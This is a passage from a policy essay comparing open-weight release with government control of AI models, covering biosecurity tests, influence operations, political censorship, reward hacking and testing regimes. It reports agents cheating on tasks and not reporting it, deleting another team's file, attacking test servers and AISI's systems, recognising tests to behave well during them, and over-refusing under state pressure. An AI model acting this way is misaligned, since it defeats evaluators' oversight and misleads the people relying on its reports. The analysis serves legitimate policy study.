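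Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Wallace and colleagues found that even the altered model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. They concluded that publishing the weights might slightly increase the biological ability available from open models but would not advance it substantially, and OpenAI published them.

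The method was a clear improvement on testing only the unaltered model. The conclusion is less reassuring, because it depends on other open models already being almost as capable. Marginal risk measured this way can stay small at every release while the total risk grows. OpenAI was also judging its own product. However, a high test score may exaggerate the danger, because someone who gets good answers from a model still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

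AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. If the gap is the same in biology, open-weight models reached the level of Opus 4.6 around June 2026.

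Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of protection, which developers add after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

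This matters for open release because the protection is a gap in what the model knows, and a user can't fill a gap by switching something off. But filtering has limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge, while the ability to reason about a document remains.
- The filter also removed many harmless documents. A larger developer might worry about what its model would lose.
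- The models were small. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need much stricter filtering.
- Results differ between attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed.
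- It works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic, or for a habit such as refusing harmful requests.

Casper, O'Brien and their colleagues also leave open whether filtering can prevent misuse for hacking. A model needs much of the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it, so removing this knowledge would make the model much less useful to the defenders that supporters of open release want to help.

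Cyberattacks and biological weapons therefore call for different measures. Filtering the training text is of little use in computer security, but a delay of a few months can help a lot because defenders can permanently fix a known flaw. The same delay helps much less in biology, where a defence can take years to develop. Filtering looks more promising there, and it doesn't require anyone to keep the weights secret. A government could allow a developer to publish a model if the developer had filtered the training text and outside testers had tried and failed to restore the missing knowledge. This rule would leave most uses of open models untouched, but it would protect people only from the models of developers who had to follow it.

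## Misinformation and political persuasion

A model can contribute to false beliefs in three ways. People can use it to produce propaganda, it can make mistakes, and a government can shape its output. Open release makes propaganda harder to trace, and government control gives the state more power over model output. Mistakes occur under both approaches.

### Monitoring and labels

An influence operation is a campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. A group that runs one through a hosted model must send its plans and drafts to the host. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that a social media site usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, but a model's host may notice while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. No outsider sees this stage if the operators run downloaded weights instead.

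A host can also label what its model produces. Tse and colleagues mention watermarks, metadata tags and content credentials. With one common text watermark, the host's software uses a secret key to select half of the vocabulary before the model picks each word, then nudges the model towards that half. Someone with the key can later count how many words in a post fall in the selected half. In ordinary text, about 100 of every 200 words will do so by chance, and the probability of finding 130 or more is less than one in 50,000.

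People who run the weights themselves can leave out the software that watermarks the model's text. A developer can try to train a watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the weights. Platforms and fact-checkers then lose a way to recognise machine-made text, and investigators lose a clue to its source.

Even for hosted models, labels are easy to weaken, because an operator can have a second model paraphrase the text. Some operators also try to hide the style of AI writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably Russian, who asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes. A Ghanaian news site published one of this user's articles with the dashes deleted, which left the text garbled.

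Labels also show only where a text came from, not whether it is true. If most AI-written text carried a label, readers might come to trust unlabelled text more, which would help propagandists who use an open model to produce text without labels.

### Operations with and without a host

CopyCop, a covert Russian network, has used language models without an AI company hosting them. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counts more than 300 websites that the network created in 2025, many posing as local news outlets. The company believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. It found evidence that CopyCop generates articles on its own computers with versions of Meta's Llama 3 that have no safeguards. Russian military intelligence reportedly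 helped pay for the equipment.

The models mostly rewrote real news as filler so that the sites looked like working newspapers. One site accidentally published a model's note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". A Moscow institute probably prepared the more damaging material, such as deepfake videos and forged documents. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted mentions on social media. But pro-Russian influencers promoted the network's stories, which regularly drew high engagement from real users.

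No host could close CopyCop's account. Recorded Future could still trace the operation through shared servers, domain registrations and throwaway email addresses, but only once its sites were online.

Stricter control of frontier releases would not have stopped it. The two models that Recorded Future identified have about 8 billion weights each, small enough to run on a good laptop. They were far behind the frontier in 2025, and licensing schemes for frontier models generally exempt models like these.

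Developers can more easily interrupt operations that use closed models. Anthropic describes nine that it caught between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that seemed to change its politics to suit its clients. The agency used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic closed the account before the sites had built a real audience.

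A refusal does not necessarily stop an operation, though. In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user's other reports, police teams had experimented with their own copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

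Anthropic has also seen banned users move to open models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The article's example is about surveillance rather than propaganda. After Anthropic cut off a project in Mali, the government ran its system locally with other models.

OpenAI still learned about the wider programme, because the Chinese user had been editing reports on it with ChatGPT. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI would have learned none of this if the user had edited them with a local copy of Qwen, so hosting the model was more useful for exposing this operation than for preventing it.

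### The distribution argument

In March 2023, soon after copies of LLaMA began circulating, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan questioned predictions of a wave of disinformation. They argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations, since a propagandist could already write more than anybody would read. The harder task, they said, is distribution, or reaching people who will pay attention and believe the lies. They proposed that people reconsider the risk if no malicious use was reported over the next few months.

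Such reports are common now, but the operations' results mostly support the argument. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single ChatGPT request, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. The Chinese police unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments.

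Anthropic likewise found that most of the material drew little or no real engagement. Operations that could use state media, including radio and television, had the widest reach.

Some propagandists barely need AI to produce text. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a website that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the site were copied from elsewhere. Copying was already free, so a better text generator would have helped the site little.

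However, this evidence is biased because AI companies report the operations they interrupt. Some of these failed to find an audience because of the interruption, while CopyCop kept running and found one.

Counting views also misses harassment, which needs to reach only a few people, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument offers little reassurance to people a state wants to silence. The Chinese user's reports describe a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and thousands of false complaints about another critic's account. According to the reports, some of the targets lost followers or stopped posting. OpenAI could not verify everything in these reports, but Voice of America had described the fake obituaries in 2023.

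AI may also make misinformation easier to distribute. Anthropic banned a user who had built a system with about 1,000 fake X accounts for use in Malaysian politics. The software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before deploying it. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread to real communities, but this kind of automation targets distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan identified as the bottleneck.

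### Persuasion by conversation

Kapoor and Narayanan made one exception to their argument. They thought personalised conversation was probably the greatest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud, because it can persuade people much better than a message sent to everyone.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of this idea. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average.

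GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than with a 200-word written argument. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of the conversations remained. Personalisation mattered much less, as giving a model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

The finding most relevant to open release is that a small model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train the second model, a version of GPT-4o, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This increased Llama's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached almost 12.

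In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models "can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones. However, the improvement came from a separate judge model. Fine-tuning Llama itself on about 9,000 persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. The researchers had trained the judge, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, so the experiment did not test whether a propagandist could get the same result with open models alone. Using only open models seems likely to work, but the propagandist would need a suitable judge and a large set of conversations with people whose opinions they had measured.

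Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. For the small and large Llama models together, the judge increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The effect was much larger in the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
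| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate share | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims | About 0.9 | About 6.6 |

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the false claims do not seem to have changed people's minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of supplying so much information, so a campaign could mislead voters with such a chatbot even if nobody on its staff intended to lie.

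*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

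The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Open models can also write quickly and at length, so they may share much of this advantage, but the study tested only closed systems.

Despite these results, someone with a persuasive chatbot still has to find people willing to talk to it. The participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consider it unclear whether people would otherwise choose to sustain such demanding political conversations.

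The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. A company that wanted to sway its users, or a government that could make the company do so, would not need fake accounts or influencers. The distribution argument therefore makes open release look less dangerous when the propagandist is an outsider, but government control look more dangerous when the propagandist is the state.

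### Mistakes nobody intended

Models also mislead people by accident, and newer ones are not always more accurate. In one of the 2025 experiments, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-3.5 was over two years older. The models were being used to persuade people, so these rates may not apply to everyday questions.

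A model's host can fix or introduce a fault for all its customers at once. Between August 2024 and March 2025, updates to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive in these tests and reduced its share of accurate claims by 12.5 points. Users of an open-weight model can avoid such an update by keeping the old version, but they also keep its faults.

A licensing authority could test models for accuracy before release, though the American framework of August 2026 concentrates on national security. Neither open release nor government control has a clear advantage here. Users benefit most from being able to compare answers from models with different weaknesses, and they would lose that check in a country where everyone relied on one approved model.

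### Political censorship in Chinese models

Some missing or false answers are deliberate. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit, among other things, content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and subjects that the government had censored elsewhere. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the time. The other five models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

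Some answers were worse than a refusal, because users may not notice when a model omits facts or confidently invents them. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. However, the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were also within that range, at about 8 per cent, so not every wrong answer is a sign of censorship.

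Decades of censorship have also removed material from the Chinese internet, and a model cannot learn what is missing from its training text. To test whether this could explain the results, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between the two groups of models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu consider regulation a likely cause but caution that their study cannot prove it.

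Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this more precisely by giving ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also less likely to help organise people than to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but suppressed posts that could mobilise people.

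The models were less selective than those censors, refusing even some criticism that posed little risk of protest. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because refusing too much is a company's safest policy if the state punishes it for allowing forbidden content but not for blocking harmless content.

### Censorship in downloaded weights

Running a Chinese model elsewhere avoids only part of this control. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own online service, which answered some sensitive questions with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Such a filter can operate outside the model, and people who download the weights can then avoid it.

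Running an open-weight model locally does not remove the behavior its developer trained into the weights. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Naseh and colleagues compared DeepSeek's online service with copies of its models that they ran locally. The local copies of R1 still avoided politically charged questions in several languages, and models distilled from R1 did too. Liu and colleagues also found a higher refusal rate for requests about China among open-weight models. A company outside China that builds a product on such a model could therefore spread Chinese restrictions without an order from Beijing.

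A company can also try to remove a model's political restrictions by fine-tuning, which can weaken them just as it weakens safeguards. Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. But the company has to know about a restriction before removing it, and answers that omit information without saying so are harder to find than refusals.

People who avoid Chinese models can still encounter Chinese state influence. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's view when they answered in Chinese than when they answered in English. Waight and co-authors (2026) traced such effects to state-coordinated media in training data. A government can therefore affect models it does not regulate by controlling what people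 publish in its language.

### Deciding what is false

China's rules openly serve political ends, but even a government that only wanted to stop misinformation could suppress accurate information. Suppose a health ministry can order every licensed model to stop repeating false medical claims, and people begin asking about an outbreak that the ministry denies. The order would stop a rumour if the ministry is right, but it would block a real warning if the ministry is mistaken or lying. Users would see the same refusal in both cases and have one fewer way to find out which it is.

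Officials are also most likely to misjudge claims that embarrass them, since they have a motive to believe those claims are false. A democracy could make this worse by fining developers for spreading falsehoods but never for suppressing the truth. Developers would then have the same reason to make their models refuse too much that Liu and colleagues see in China.

Some narrow rules are much safer than a general power over "misinformation". For example, if a rule requires models to give the correct polling date, anyone can check the answer against a published calendar. A general power would also cover disputed claims, where the evidence may change and the government may have a stake in the answer.

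To correct official mistakes, people outside the government would need to know what it had suppressed. This is harder with models than with social media because, as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked the question sees a model's refusal. The government would have to publish its orders and let independent researchers put the same sensitive questions to every licensed model. A court would need the power to overturn an order while the suppressed warning was still useful. The public would also need newspapers and models that the government did not control, or a correction might never reach them.

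Open weights provide some of this without official permission. Researchers could run R1 themselves and show that its restrictions did not come only from DeepSeek's online filter, which would have been much harder if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. But having many sources does not guarantee that they are honest. CopyCop created a fake fact-checking organisation called Truefact, with sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The seller of the Malaysian system presented it as a tool against disinformation and sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success.

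Governments can also act against influence operations without deciding what is true. Fake accounts, forged court documents and hidden sponsors are deceptive whatever the message, and rules against them work equally well whether the text comes from an open model, a closed model or a person. According to the Chinese user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. These rules would do less against state broadcasters such as RT, which distribute propaganda under their own names.

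## Gaming of proxies by models, developers and regulators

In the persuasion experiments, picking Llama's replies for their predicted effect on opinions also made them slightly less accurate, so predicted persuasion was a bad proxy for how well Llama informed voters. More ordinary proxies are also imperfect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed software tests for working code.

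Models and developers can exploit gaps between a proxy and what it is meant to measure, and regulators can overlook them. To catch these problems, outsiders can run their own tests if the weights are published, while a government can demand the records behind the developer's tests.

### How a model games its reward

Developers cannot ask people to rate every answer a model gives during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer relies too heavily on this proxy. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion weights supplied the "true" reward instead. The researchers trained smaller proxies on its choices between pairs of answers, then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked how the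 large model scored them.

In one method, best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to the same prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. The true reward *R* of the chosen answers followed this formula:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.2 with 10 answers, 2.4 with 1,000 and 3.2 with 60,000. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast further selection reduces the gain.

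With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at *d* = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and to zero at *d* = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than the original model's. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

These values make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic. Reaching *d* = 5 by this method would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt, and in the experiments the true reward could start to fall much earlier. The formula itself has good support, though, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

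Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, and both follow a bell curve, then on average only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true reward. Noise of this kind would slow the growth of the true reward but would not make it fall. A fall requires errors that become more common as answers are selected for high proxy scores. For instance, a proxy may give longer answers higher scores because they tend to be better, and continue to do so when answers are so long that this is no longer true.

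Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model helped only in the way that stopping training early would have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that results also rise and then fall with training methods that have no separate reward model, so developers cannot avoid the problem just by dropping that component.

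### Cheating by current models

Models that carry out long tasks have more chances to exploit a score than models that only answer questions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to have done so mainly to learn how a test scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for both closed and open-weight models:

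| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (closed) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (closed) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 62.8% |

These results do not show that openness makes models cheat, because publishing a model's weights does not change them. Four models are also a very small sample, and Google's closed models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, a wider spread than that of all the open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter most. The figures are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to developers.

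The difference still matters to buyers. For now, a hospital that insists on running a model on its own computers would have to choose among models that cheat more often than the best closed ones.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also points to training as a cause of cheating. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests, but more capable models did not clearly do so more often. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the computer running the test. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. A model taking it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

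Asking models whether they had cheated did not work well. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore has staff read the records of its tests before publishing results.

Open weights make it easier to inspect a model's reasoning, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can record everything it generates. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI developed and controls. A government could order a closed developer to hand over such records, but the public could not.

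### Choosing the best score

A developer can also game a test by taking it many times and reporting the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4, an open-weight model family, and didn't have to publish the scores of versions it decided not to release.

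This is best-of-*n* sampling again, applied to whole models instead of answers. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, but luck in the voting gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

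LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the copies' scores was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a developer can benefit from noise by picking the higher of two noisy scores. LMArena's better reply is that new votes after a model's release gradually correct the error. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrive.

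The original paper reports a much larger advantage, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread of scores. The gain from luck alone is therefore probably small.

A developer may gain more by training a model to suit Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little at other tasks. LMArena replies that the test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to a ranking by human voters.

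The two sides give similar figures for open models' share of the ranking's data, although they also appear to disagree about whether the site neglected those models. LMArena says the share was 40.9 per cent and accuses its critics of putting it at only 8.8 per cent. But the critics' 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models. They counted another 29.7 per cent for open-weight models, which brings their total to nearly 39 per cent. The site had roughly as many open models as closed ones, so the average open model still received considerably less data than the average closed one.

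Meta sought a flattering score even though it released its models openly, and this was exposed without a regulator. Many of the critics had a stake in the ranking because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete in it. The ranking site has since changed some of its practices. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers could still test several private versions of a model in April 2026, but a pre-release score remained preliminary until enough new votes had come in.

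### Computing power as a measure of danger

A regulator cannot examine every model closely, so it needs an easy way to pick out the dangerous ones. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter because the amount of computing correlates with risk, can be calculated before training begins, and is hard to disguise. Measures of what a model can do track risk better but take much more work.

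Training compute is an indirect proxy for harm. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to examine, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that training compute does not measure how a model reaches the public. Two models trained with the same amount of compute fall on the same side of a compute threshold even if one never leaves its developer's computers and anyone can download the other.

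Developers can also stay below a threshold on training compute without giving up much ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model, and using more compute for each answer. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

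None of the threshold regimes covered by *Beyond Training* imposes duties based on the computing used to generate answers. With open weights, only the user knows how much that is. A user could have a modest model write 1,000 attempts at attacking a test server and keep the one that works. Gao's formula is little reason for reassurance here, because the user is selecting for the goal itself, a working attack, rather than a proxy for it.

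A fixed threshold will also catch more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far from the frontier by then. If the regulator raises the threshold to reduce its workload, it will miss more of the small but capable models.

### Passing a safety test

Testing what a model does is better than counting the operations used to train it, but models increasingly behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

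Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and passes all the safe ones. The regulator approves 910 models, of which 10 (about 1 per cent) are dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well during it. The test catches only 45, and 55 of the 955 approved models (about 6 per cent) are dangerous. The number of failures has halved from 90 to 45, so a regulator might wrongly conclude that models are getting safer.

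Volkswagen did something similar with cars. In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 480,000 diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

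Volkswagen's diesels passed the official test, so regulators had not found their excess emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from ordinary cars on the road with portable equipment, and in May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the limit. The researchers could not tell why, and for more than a year the company blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth only when federal and Californian regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

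The outsiders made their discovery because anyone could buy or rent the car and drive it under conditions that Volkswagen had not chosen. Researchers can test a model just as freely if its weights are published. With a hosted model, they depend on a company that could recognise a tester's account and treat it differently, much as the cars behaved differently when they detected a test.

Investigating a language model may be harder than investigating Volkswagen, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at its developer intending it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, so investigators could find the code and people who knew about it.

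### Many testers or one inspector

Supporters of open release want many independent people to test the weights. Supporters of government control want an inspector who can legally demand a developer's training records. Each can catch things that the other would miss:

| | Many testers with the weights | One inspector with legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Can begin | After publication | Before release, or during training |
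| Variety of tests | Wide, if the testers work independently | Limited by the inspector's staff and ideas |
| Discarded versions and their scores | Hidden | Visible in the records |
| Test questions in the training data | Hard to prove | Visible in the records |
| Power to require a fix | None | Yes, but not over copies already downloaded |

One advantage of open release is that models face a wider variety of tests. The blog post *reward hacking* describes how researchers who had built a new set of programming puzzles noticed that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was scoring suspiciously well. The model was tampering with the programming language so that its answers counted as correct, instead of solving the puzzles. The researchers had not seen this in their 2024 experiments, and they then checked around 80 open-weight models. A government inspector with one standard test could easily have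 recorded the high score without investigating it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, likewise count a broader pool of evaluators among the main benefits of publishing weights.

Adding testers helps less if they all use the same benchmark, because their results will share its faults. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*) identified eight recurring flaws in tests for AI agents and turned them into a checklist for test designers, which could help both volunteers and governments.

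Even excellent outside testers see only the version that a developer chose to publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a developer tests 27 such versions, the number Meta tested on the leaderboard, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75 per cent. Someone who downloads the version that passed cannot know about the other 26, but an inspector who can read the training records can count the attempts and demand a fresh test.

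An inspector without legal power sees only what the developer agrees to show. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back and gave them more data, which the investigators thought greatly improved their report. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and earlier incidents in training were outside the scope. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to real inspection because it lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and obtain access to the model.

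An inspector with legal power can still use a bad test. Developers will learn what earns a pass, and an agency under pressure to finish its reviews on time may not look for reasons to distrust one. AISI worries that such pressure could prevent testers from checking properly for cheating. Outsiders can't point out a bad test if they have never seen it, and the White House kept the American review framework of August private.

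Some of this secrecy is justified. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private because published ones can end up in training data, and a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers. A regulator could keep its current questions secret and publish each set, with the results, when it retires that set. Researchers could then run the old questions on open-weight models and check whether a pass had predicted how those models behaved in use.

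## Locking in one set of values

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes value lock-in as an event after which a single value system persists for an extremely long time. If most people came to share bad values, partly through the models they use, those values would be harder to replace than a bad safety test, which a regulator can change once it discovers the problem.

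Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave a broader definition in "AGI and Lock-in". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) They say global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors could have adopted many different values before it, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best available.

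This definition does not require change to be impossible, so it includes cases where rulers could revise their values but never will. Lock-in is a matter of degree, because the definition does not specify how much smaller the set must become. The definition applies to good values as well as bad ones, so the permanent abolition of slavery everywhere would qualify.

### How values could become entrenched

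Language models could contribute to lock-in in four steps:

1. *Mediation.* A few models come to handle much of what people read and write.
2. *Influence.* The models' answers change people's opinions.
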